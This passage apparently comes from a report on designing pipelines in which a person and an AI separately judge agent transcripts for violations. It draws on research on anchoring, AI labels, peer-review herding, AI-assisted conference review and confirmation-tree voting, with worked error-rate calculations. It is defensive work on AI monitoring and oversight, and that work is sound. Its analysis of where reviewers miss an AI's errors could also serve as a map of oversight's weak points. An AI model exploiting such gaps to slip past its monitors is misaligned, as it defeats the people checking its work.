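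People also misjudge what an AI's answer adds to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the predictions as independent of their own information. Telling them to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but not the second.

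### What to reveal

A reviewer has to see the AI's verdict to respond to a disagreement with it. The pipeline's designers can choose whether to also show the AI's confidence, its reasons, the label "AI" and the opinions of other models.

A reviewer can use the AI's confidence level to judge how seriously to take a disagreement, provided that the AI is right more often when it is more confident. But seeing a confident prediction can also lead people to do less of their own work, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. This is less of a problem if the reviewer has already read the transcript and locked a verdict, although a confident AI prediction could still discourage a careful second look.

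The Delphi experiments support giving reasons along with answers, and in agent monitoring a reason can point to evidence that the reviewer can check. For example, "Line 212 copies a password" is more useful than a paragraph arguing that the agent behaved suspiciously. But an explanation can also persuade without informing. In the knee-scan study by Cabitza and colleagues, the AI's heat maps seemed to do harm when radiologists saw them after committing to a diagnosis.

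Letting reviewers investigate the AI's answer themselves may not solve this problem. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), people evaluating an AI system's answers became more confident in them after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The pipeline can instead give the reviewer a narrow question, such as whether line 212 does what the AI says it does.

Delphi panels hide names so that nobody defers to rank, and a designer might hide the label "AI" for a similar reason. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how the label affects whether people correct mistakes. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the score to a colleague or an AI. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. In the harsh version, four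 answers were right, so the score should have been 8, and in the lenient version, one was right, so it should have been 2.

When the proposed score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.38 points with the "colleague" label and 1.58 with the "AI" label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the errors averaged 1.93 and 1.81 points respectively. This difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval included an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

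The reason for the difference is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh scores unchanged because they credited the AI with ability and responsibility. But the teachers rated these qualities only after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

A harsh score is roughly like a false alarm, and a lenient one is like a missed violation. If the result carried over to agent monitoring, the "AI" label would make reviewers more likely to uphold false alarms, without clearly affecting how they treat missed violations. But removing the label would leave most of the errors. Teachers were well over a point off even when they thought a colleague had proposed the score, and even with every answer already marked for them. No group graded the exercise without a proposed score, so it is unclear how much of the error came from anchoring.

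In another experiment, the label made no difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the label. Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, but the result is a reason not to rely on a label to make people sceptical.

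Hiding the label also withholds information a reviewer could use. A reviewer who knows the second opinion comes from an AI trained on the team's past verdicts has reason to discount its agreement. The AI's measured rates of misses and false alarms on similar cases would be more informative than the label alone.

Showing a reviewer several AIs' answers separately gives them more to compare, but also creates a majority they may conform to. In an online experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people each make 50 yes-or-no predictions about whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants answered first, then saw the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

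On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The AIs were decision trees, with explanations written by a language model. The trees were trained on the same data, so their errors probably overlapped, as in Kohli's panel of language models.

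Unanimous panels were much harder to resist than divided ones. The table shows what participants did when they disagreed with the majority of three AIs.

| Task | AIs | Switched when the AIs were right | Kept their answer when the AIs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Divided | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 31% | 75% |
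| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Divided | 37% | 65% |

It is reasonable for people to follow a unanimous panel more often, because unanimous panels are usually right more often. But people may also give up correct answers when the AIs share a mistake. A single dissenter made people much more willing to keep a correct answer, but also less willing to accept good advice.

In five-member panels, participants' accuracy improved after they saw a four-to-one split but did not improve significantly after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people. In a follow-up with 88 more participants, presenting the AIs in a more human-like way did not change average performance.

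A pipeline with several AI reviewers could therefore show one combined verdict, the strongest reason on each side, and how the reviewers split. If their errors are strongly correlated, it should also show the effective number of independent reviewers, so that "five out of five" isn't mistaken for five separate confirmations.

### Which verdict to act on

The company can allow revision and still keep the blind verdicts. In the running example, discarding them would lose valuable information. If human and AI errors are independent, the two sets of blind verdicts together flag 196 of the week's 200 violations, including 36 that only the AI catches and 16 that only the person catches.

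Suppose the reviewer then sees the AI's verdicts and responds as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did with one AI on the income task. Those participants switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 49% of the time when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the reviewer would accept about 21 of the 36 violations that only the AI flagged and keep about 8 of the 16 that only they flagged. The final total would be 173 violations caught, more than the 160 the reviewer caught blind but fewer than the 180 the AI caught alone. With the rates from the other two tasks, the total would be 168 or 169. Trained reviewers may respond differently, but they would have to judge disagreements almost perfectly to match the 196 violations in the blind records combined.

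Revision is more useful for removing false alarms. If the person and the AI each wrongly flag 5% of the clean transcripts, their blind verdicts disagree on about 983 transcripts a week, of which 52 contain a violation. Spending five minutes revisiting each disagreement would take 82 hours a week. That may be worthwhile if it clears most of the 931 false alarms and dismisses few of the 52 violations.

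To limit those losses, the pipeline can make a flag harder to withdraw than to add. Adding a flag would only require citing lines as evidence, while withdrawing one would require explaining why the cited lines are harmless. One round of revision is enough for this, and the pipeline logs the revised verdict beside the blind one.

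## What peer review shows about discussion after independent reports

Journals, conferences and funding agencies ask several experts to judge the same paper or grant proposal. Each expert files a report without seeing the others, then reads them and may revise. This process resembles a mutually blind pipeline followed by a round of revision. Researchers have run randomised experiments on it, with working scientists judging real submissions. Boudreau, who has collected the published experiments, notes that causal research on peer review is still limited.

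Peer review also has no known correct answers to check decisions against. When NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tested its review process in 2014, two independent committees disagreed on about 25% of acceptance decisions (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The experiments on discussion therefore measure how much reviewers influence each other, and only rarely whether this makes them more accurate.

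### The stages, and two kinds of blinding

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, describe the stages at ICML, another large AI conference:

> Reviewers file separate reports → authors reply → reviewers read each other's reports, discuss and revise → area chair and programme chairs decide

An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the discussion of a batch of papers. Reviewers are supposed to correct each other's misunderstandings and either agree or narrow their dispute to specific points that the chairs can settle. But many say nothing, and at NeurIPS 2016 reviewers posted a message in only 30% of 13,674 reviewer-paper pairs.

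Other institutions disclose verdicts at different points. The journal *Science* lets reviewers read each other's reports and update their own before the editor receives the final versions, while *eLife* merges the reports into one opinion. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration talk in an open meeting and then vote by pressing hidden buttons. The secret vote protects them from pressure while they vote, but they have already heard each other's views, so their votes are not blind judgments.

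Double-blind review guards against favouritism by hiding names, but reviewers can still copy each other's verdicts if they see them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list bias based on authors' characteristics among the known faults of human review. They add that AI reviewers may have learned from human writing to favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. In agent monitoring, the equivalent of the author's name is the name of the model or team behind a transcript, which a company can remove from both judges' files.

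The reviewers' own status matters too. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Dubrovsky and colleagues, in which a group's decision depended partly on how members' status interacted with the view of whoever first proposed a concrete solution. Hiding names should weaken such effects, but some differences in how people respond to disagreement remain.

### How far other people's scores move experts

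In *Social Influence among Experts*, first issued as a working paper in 2019, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues kept identities hidden and disclosed only scores. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to score 47 proposals from 1 to 8 in a real competition for medical research ideas. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", attributed to other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and always placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again. All reviewers could then revise their scores.

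Reviewers revised their scores in 47% of the 393 reviews where they saw the invented scores. Nobody revised a score in the 30 control reviews, so a second look alone did not change scores. All but one of the revisions went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by one point. Reviewers revised about as often when the invented scores supposedly came from their own discipline (48%) as when they supposedly came from another (46%).

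Some reviewers revised their judgments much more often than others. After adjusting for seniority, confidence and expertise, women revised about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was largest in fields with few women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers revised about 24 points less often than the rest. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says that revising is generally good, but the worry is that some groups do it more than others.

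Becker's online crowds improved because the people who revised least tended to be the most accurate, but that does not seem to have been true of these reviewers. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured the quality of a review by how far its score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. On this measure men and women did about equally well, and highly cited reviewers did no better than others. The measure is imperfect, since reviewers can agree with their colleagues and still be wrong, but it gives no sign that the reviewers who gained extra influence by revising less were more accurate.

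This influence is small in any one case. Suppose a highly cited reviewer gives a proposal 3 and a colleague gives it 7. If the first has a 26% chance of moving one point towards the other, and the second has a 50% chance, their expected average falls from 5 to about 4.9. But the shift always favours the highly cited reviewers, and a small difference can decide a close competition. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of six winning proposals would still have won under the revised scores. The scores that prompted the revisions were made up, so this turnover would have been pure noise. The organisers avoided it by basing the awards on the first scores.

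Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24%. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with another in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for $250,000 of funding. The second experiment used a 9-point scale and showed reviewers a low, middling or high range of scores, chosen at random. Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.76 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.45 after seeing higher ones, compared with reviewers who saw scores close to their own.

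Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias, but the evidence is weaker than those two figures make it look. Reviewers who had given a very high score could only be shown lower ones, and those who had given a very low score could only be shown higher ones, so the comparison partly reflects who gives extreme scores. Among the 430 reviews with middling first scores, where the reviewer could have been shown either higher or lower scores, the changes were −0.63 and +0.56, a difference in size well within the margin of error. When the researchers compared the same person's reviews of different proposals, the gap reappeared (−0.91 and +0.51), though with large standard errors.

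The reasons reviewers gave point more clearly to an asymmetry. In the second experiment, 85% of comments from people who had seen lower scores were about the proposal itself, and these often named a weakness the reviewer had missed. The share was 74% among people who had seen higher scores and 62% among those who had seen similar ones. This last group more often wrote that they were confident or that everyone agreed. If the same holds in agent monitoring, reviewers who see a colleague's flag will go back to the transcript, while those who see a colleague's "no violation" will mostly feel reassured. Seeing flags would then help reviewers catch violations but cause more false alarms, and an early "no violation" would be the more dangerous verdict to leak.

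### Whether the first speaker sways the outcome

If seeing other people's scores moves experts this much, the person who opens a discussion might have an advantage. In a 1987 study by McGuire and colleagues, the first solution anyone proposed predicted the group's decision better than the average of the members' earlier private opinions. But the people who spoke first chose to, and they may have been assertive enough to win the argument whenever they spoke.

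Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2020 to separate the two explanations. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed close to borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They had to invite both reviewers, because asking only the favourable one would have changed who took part as well as who went first. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

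Not everyone did as asked, but the two groups still differed greatly in who opened the discussion. The favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in one group and 9% in the other. On a scale of 1 to 6, opening reviewers had given an average initial score of 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other. The mix of participants was about the same in both groups.

| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Unfavourable reviewer asked to open |
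|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |
| Change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |

The difference in acceptance rates is in the opposite direction to what herding predicts, and it is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −8 to +1 percentage points). The trial therefore suggests that any advantage from speaking first is small. But the request changed who opened in only about 44% of discussions, so an advantage of two or three percentage points in those discussions is still compatible with the data.

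The order in which reviewers received information makes this result easier to reconcile with the grant experiments. At ICML, every reviewer had filed a report and could read the others' before discussion began, so the opening message told them little new. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that forming an opinion first may have protected reviewers from herding. The trial cannot confirm this because no group discussed papers without filing reports first. It also involved only people, and an AI that opens every discussion might have more influence than a different colleague each time.

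The order made no difference, but discussion reduced the spread of scores by about a fifth and hardly moved the average, much as in the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, however, say that people often complain that reviewers update their scores too little, and describe the evidence on the whole cycle of reply and revision as mixed.

A 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues, summarised by Stelmakh and colleagues, examined such convergence in medical review. Pairs of reviewers judged the quality of patients' care and then discussed their judgments. Discussion increased agreement within pairs, but not between reviewers in different pairs. If it had brought each pair closer to the truth, the pairs should also have moved closer together, so each pair seems to have settled on its own answer.

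### Where conferences and journals put the AI's report

Reviewers were using AI before organisers had decided where it belonged in the review process. Thakkar and colleagues quote an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024, another large AI conference, had help from a language model. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot before forming an opinion turns a human-first procedure into an AI-first one, and the organisers may never find out.

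Official uses of AI vary in what it produces and when people see it.

| Venue | What the AI produced | Who saw it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Comments on a filed review | The reviewer, about an hour after filing, and the programme chairs |
| AAAI-26 | A review of each paper, without a score | Senior members, beside the human reviews; later the authors and the other reviewers |
| *NEJM AI* | Extra reviews of clinical trial papers | Editors, for papers they already expected to accept |
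| *Alignment* (planned) | A report on each paper | Reviewers, after filing their own reports |

AAAI-26, a conference held in January 2026, ran the largest of these experiments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, working in several stages with a code interpreter and web search, reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the conference gave the system only the anonymous paper, so human verdicts could not anchor it.

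In Phase 1, the AI's review was added to at least two human reviews, and senior members then chose which papers would continue. The AI's review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation. Leaving out the score removes what is easiest to copy, but a long list of weaknesses also conveys an opinion. Authors whose papers did not continue could not respond to the AI's criticisms.

Papers that survived Phase 1 went to additional reviewers in Phase 2. Under the rules that AAAI (2025) published for authors, these reviewers could not open any Phase 1 review, including the AI's, until they had submitted their own. They did know that the paper had survived, which is a mild hint that earlier reviewers favoured it. After the discussion, a senior member also received an AI summary of the reviews and the debate. This summary came too late to affect the reviews, but it could still influence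 the senior member's recommendation.

The planned *Alignment* journal intends to give reviewers an AI report only after they have filed their own, "to avoid anchoring". Its development blog, Alignment journal, also surveys policies elsewhere. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers state a preference between a policy that bans language models completely and one that allows them for understanding a paper and polishing prose but not for evaluating it. Nature's journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to outside services and require them to disclose any use of AI.

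The blog's editors consider it infeasible to stop reviewers using AI. ICLR's experience with its 2026 conference supports this view. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the organisers had to restate their policy on undisclosed AI use. A company can prevent such use more easily than a conference because it can control which tools its reviewers have open while they judge a transcript.

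NeurIPS has enforced a similar rule, though its aim was to get reviews in on time. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) explains that in 2025, reviewers who had also submitted papers could not see the reviews of their own work until they had filed the ones they owed. The rule suggests that making people file first can also give them a reason to finish, if they want to read what is withheld until then.

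### What the AI's comments changed

ICLR 2025 provides the best evidence on AI comments that arrive after the human report, because Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose which reviews would get them. About half of the 44,831 reviews were selected to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI read the paper and the review but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and did not add criticisms of its own. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

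Reviewers rewrote 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. Those who rewrote a review added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the new version in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so 89% overstates the improvement in a typical review.

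The feedback barely changed verdicts. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for papers with none, also not a significant difference. An AI can therefore help people explain a verdict without noticeably changing it, at least when it comments on clarity. The trial did not test what would happen if the AI argued for the opposite verdict.

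AAAI-26 did give reviewers an AI's opinion of the paper, but every paper received one, so there was no comparison group for measuring its effect on human scores. Of the reviewers and senior members who answered a voluntary survey, 13.8% said the AI's review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% said it had not. The experiment with product reviews and AI summaries suggested that people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so the 13.8% may be too low. A company could get a better estimate by withholding the AI's report in a random share of cases until people have made their final decisions.

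Russo Latona and colleagues reported evidence in 2024 that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates, and King and Worthington cite their work as a sign that AI reviewers can be too lenient. An oversight pipeline that was also too lenient would pass more violations.

### How much weight the AI's report deserves

AI reviews are now often better than human ones. King and Worthington compared the two on 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to help authors before they submit to a journal. In a survey, 88% of responding authors rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts in two setups, one with only the human reviewers' instructions and the other with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

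GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews. King and Worthington report that it ranked the AI's above the human's in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every aspect of reviewing. The AI's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no invented sources. Because an AI judge may favour AI writing, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to choose blind. Three editors picked the AI's review in 26 of 30 comparisons, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

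Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had more mixed results. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The Harvard result justifies giving an AI's criticisms serious weight, but not letting the AI's verdict overrule the person's. The service had told its reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should accept it, and a reviewer who is excellent at finding faults can still be poor at judging whether they justify rejection. King and Worthington also compared the quality of whole reviews, but the usefulness of a second judge depends on what that judge catches that the first one misses.

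The AAAI survey addresses that question more directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Among reviewers and senior members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

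Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The AAAI system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. The system's lowest rate was 45%, for errors about a paper's significance. The stage dedicated to those errors had found 53%, so some were lost when the system condensed its notes into a final review. A pipeline that collects a short verdict from an AI could lose evidence in the same way, so it should also store the working notes.

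### Rules a company can borrow

The software that withholds the AI's verdict until a reviewer submits the form should also withhold colleagues' verdicts and block access to general-purpose chatbots until then. The same rule should apply to anyone who joins later, as in Phase 2 at AAAI. If a disputed transcript goes to a second person, that person should read it and record a verdict before learning what the dispute is about.

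A fixed rule should also decide who opens a discussion. Area chairs at ICML normally choose for themselves. Some call on the reviewer with the most extreme view, while others pick by seniority or expertise. The ICML trial suggests that the choice matters little once everyone has filed a report, so the company can choose for convenience. If whoever raised the flag speaks first and cites the lines that prompted it, the others have something to check. When people differ in rank, letting the junior person speak before the senior one is a simple precaution, though no experiment described here tests it.

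The log should include the reviewer's original and revised verdicts, the reason for any change, and a list of what the reviewer had seen by then. Lane and colleagues found that comments about the merits of a proposal averaged 32 words and other comments 13, and that some reviewers wrote only that they agreed with the others. A revision adds new evidence if the reviewer cites, for example, line 212 of a transcript, but not if the only reason given is "consistent with the others". The company can also use the paired verdicts to identify reviewers who seldom change their verdicts and check whether they are more accurate.

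The company can use Hofer's design to test its discussions even when it does not know the right answers. It can send the same 100 disputed transcripts to two separate pairs of reviewers and compare their verdicts before and after each pair talks. If agreement rises from 70 to 90 transcripts within each pair but stays at 70 between the pairs, the discussions are producing consensus without making the verdicts more reliable. Both pairs should work without the AI's report, because a shared report could lead them to the same mistake and make the discussions look better than they are.

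## Combining the two judgments and breaking ties

Once the person and the AI have each recorded a blind verdict, the company needs a rule for turning the two verdicts into one action, including when they disagree. In the running example, if their errors are independent, the person and the AI disagree on about 983 of 10,000 transcripts a week, and 52 of those 983 contain a violation.

### Averages and weights

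If both judges give severity scores, the simplest rule is to average them. When one judge is more accurate, a weighted average is better. Let s be the person's typical error, t the AI's, and r the correlation between their errors. The best weight for the person's score is:

> (t² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

The AI's score gets the remaining weight. If the two judges are equally accurate, each gets half. The company has to estimate all three quantities from past cases with known answers, and if it has few such cases, equal weights may work better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that simple majority voting is surprisingly hard to beat in human groups, partly because it avoids errors in estimating weights.

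If the company weights two yes-or-no verdicts by track record, the judge with the heavier vote wins every disagreement, so the result is the same as following the better judge alone. Weights become useful when there are more judges, or when each verdict comes with a confidence level. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a violation at 90% and the person puts it at 40%. The average is 65%, so a pipeline that flags transcripts above 50% would flag this one. If the person had said 5%, the average would be 47.5% and the pipeline would clear it. This works only if both judges are right more often when they are more confident, which the company can check on past cases.

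Weighting has worked in medical diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues compared diagnoses of 2,133 written cases by physicians and language models, and found that mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Weighting suited this task because each case has many possible diagnoses. Two judges who err independently will seldom name the same wrong disease, so a diagnosis that appears on both lists is probably right. Berger and colleagues note that weighted methods like this one need a lot of training data.

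### Which error each rule reduces

The table applies five rules to the running example. It assumes that all errors are independent, that everyone flags 5% of clean transcripts by mistake, and that the second person is as accurate as the first.

| Rule | Violations missed | False alarms | Extra human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the person | 40 | 490 | 0 |
| Follow the AI | 20 | 490 | 0 |
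| Act if either flags | 4 | 956 | 0 |
| Act only if both flag | 56 | 25 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to a second person | 14 | 71 | 983 |

Acting on either flag reduces misses, and requiring both reduces false alarms. Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations since Sah and Stiglitz (1986). They call a structure a polyarchy if one approval is enough and a hierarchy if every approval is needed.

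The last rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, produces fewer errors of both kinds than either judge alone, but the extra readings would take 82 hours a week at five minutes each. Acting on a flag from either judge would catch about 10 more violations than the tree and raise 885 more false alarms, or about 85 for each extra violation. That may be worthwhile if a flag only opens an investigation, but not if it suspends an agent that customers depend on.

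A company can also change the tree's balance of misses and false alarms by adjusting the AI's threshold for flagging transcripts. Suppose a lower threshold halves the AI's miss rate to 5% and doubles its false alarm rate to 10%. The tree would then miss 11 violations instead of 14, raise 118 false alarms instead of 71, and send 1,418 transcripts to the second person. People's standards are harder to adjust this precisely.

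The tree replaces one person in a three-person majority vote with an AI. On six datasets, including skin cancer, deepfakes and geopolitical forecasts, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human vote and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. They calculated that the tree is most likely to beat both the AI and the human vote when people and the AI are about equally accurate and their verdicts are not strongly correlated. If people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree cannot beat both.

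### The tree against AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They reanalysed 10 existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets covered skin cancer and colonoscopy. The others covered product reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested.

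The researchers simulated a confirmation tree by combining the AI's verdict on each case with those of every pair of people who had judged that case without AI. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also caught a larger share of positive cases, such as cancers or deepfakes, in every dataset. The share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews.

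Explanations from the AI did not usually close the gap. In 16 further comparisons, where people saw the AI's reasoning or highlighted evidence, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. With those accuracies and independent errors, a tree would be right about 70% of the time, because the tie-breaker is little better than chance.

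The tie-breaker's skill mattered more than the first person's. The tree beat advice by 8 points when the first person was in the least accurate third, and by 1.9 points when they were in the most accurate third. When the least accurate people had one of the most accurate as a tie-breaker, the advantage grew to 17 points. A company with a few excellent reviewers should therefore have them settle disagreements, since they would need to review only a minority of cases.

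These results strongly support using the tree if the only aim is average accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.89 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people without AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the tree beat people with advice by 10.4 points. If both gaps between the tree and people with advice stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate on average until the AI was wrong in about 47% of cases. A company that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's mistakes could therefore adopt the tree and catch fewer mistakes even as average accuracy rose.

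The comparison has other limits. The simulated tie-breakers had judged ordinary cases, not a queue made up entirely of disputes. The "advice" condition mixed several orders, since some participants judged first and then revised, while others saw the AI's answer from the start. Most of the AIs were simple classifiers, and unsure answers from the one language model, ChatGPT 3.5, were counted as wrong. People may respond differently to advice from a current model, which is right more often and produces more persuasive arguments.

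### Working through the formulas

Let H be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is:

> HA + H(1 − A)H + (1 − H)AH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. With H = 0.80 and A = 0.85, the terms are 0.680, 0.096 and 0.136, which add up to 0.912.

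For advice, let U be the share of correct advice that people accept when it contradicts them, and F the share of wrong advice they accept. Assuming that nobody changes their mind after the AI agrees with them, the accuracy is:

> HA + H(1 − A)(1 − F) + (1 − H)AU

Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. At those rates, accuracy is 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.058 = 0.834. People kept most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but they rejected most of the correct advice that would have fixed a wrong answer.

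The tree's accuracy of 0.912 depends on the tie-breaker being right 80% of the time, whichever judge made the mistake. In the datasets, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. These rates reduce the second term to 0.056 and the third to 0.121, so the tree's accuracy falls to 0.857. That is still better than advice, but only slightly better than the 0.85 from following the AI alone.

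About three points of this 5.5-point drop come from the lower accuracy of the people in the datasets. The reported agreement rates imply that they were right in roughly 69% of cases, not 80%, and a tie-breaker with that accuracy would bring the tree down to 0.880. The remaining two points or so arise because people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult. A case that misleads the AI often misleads people too, and a case on which two judges have already disagreed is likely to be harder than average. A tie-breaker who has not seen anyone else's verdict is therefore still likely to repeat the AI's mistake.

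Shared difficulty could do more damage in agent monitoring. In the earlier example with 150 easy and 50 hard violations, most of the 40 that the person missed and the 20 that the AI missed were hard. If the tie-breaker finds the same violations hard as the first person does, the tree misses 31, compared with 14 when all errors are independent. It would then miss more than the AI alone, because two people would often outvote the AI when it was right about a hard transcript.

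The tree can also lower accuracy when the AI is much better than the people. With A = 0.95 and H = 0.80, the tree's accuracy is 0.944 even if all errors are independent. A company with such an AI would need a reason other than average accuracy to let people overrule it.

### Why people use advice badly

People may gain little from advice because they cannot tell good advice from bad, or because they accept too little of it. To separate these explanations, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

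> ability to discriminate: d′ = z(U) − z(F)
>
> reluctance to accept: c = −½(z(U) + z(F))

A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice, whatever its quality. Acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to accept either. The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

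The relative importance of the two problems varied between tasks. For the hotel reviews, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice, because the AI was much better than they were. For the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have let them match the tree.

In the worked example, people with a d′ of 0.43 would do best by accepting about 85% of correct advice and 72% of wrong advice. Their accuracy would rise from 0.834 to 0.857, matching the tree's. The table shows how this would affect their ability to correct the AI.

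| Procedure | Overall accuracy | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Advice, observed acceptance | 83.4% | 87% | 64% |
| Advice, best acceptance for accuracy | 85.7% | 97% | 22% |
| Tree, observed tie-breaking | 85.7% | 94% | 38% |
| Tree, independent errors | 91.2% | 96% | 64% |

Training reviewers to trust the AI more would thus add 2.3 points of accuracy but cut the share of AI errors they correct by about two-thirds. The gap between the tree and advice in the last column has the same direction as the 12-point gap measured across the datasets, but it is wider, partly because the example assumes a first person who is right 80% of the time even when the AI is wrong.

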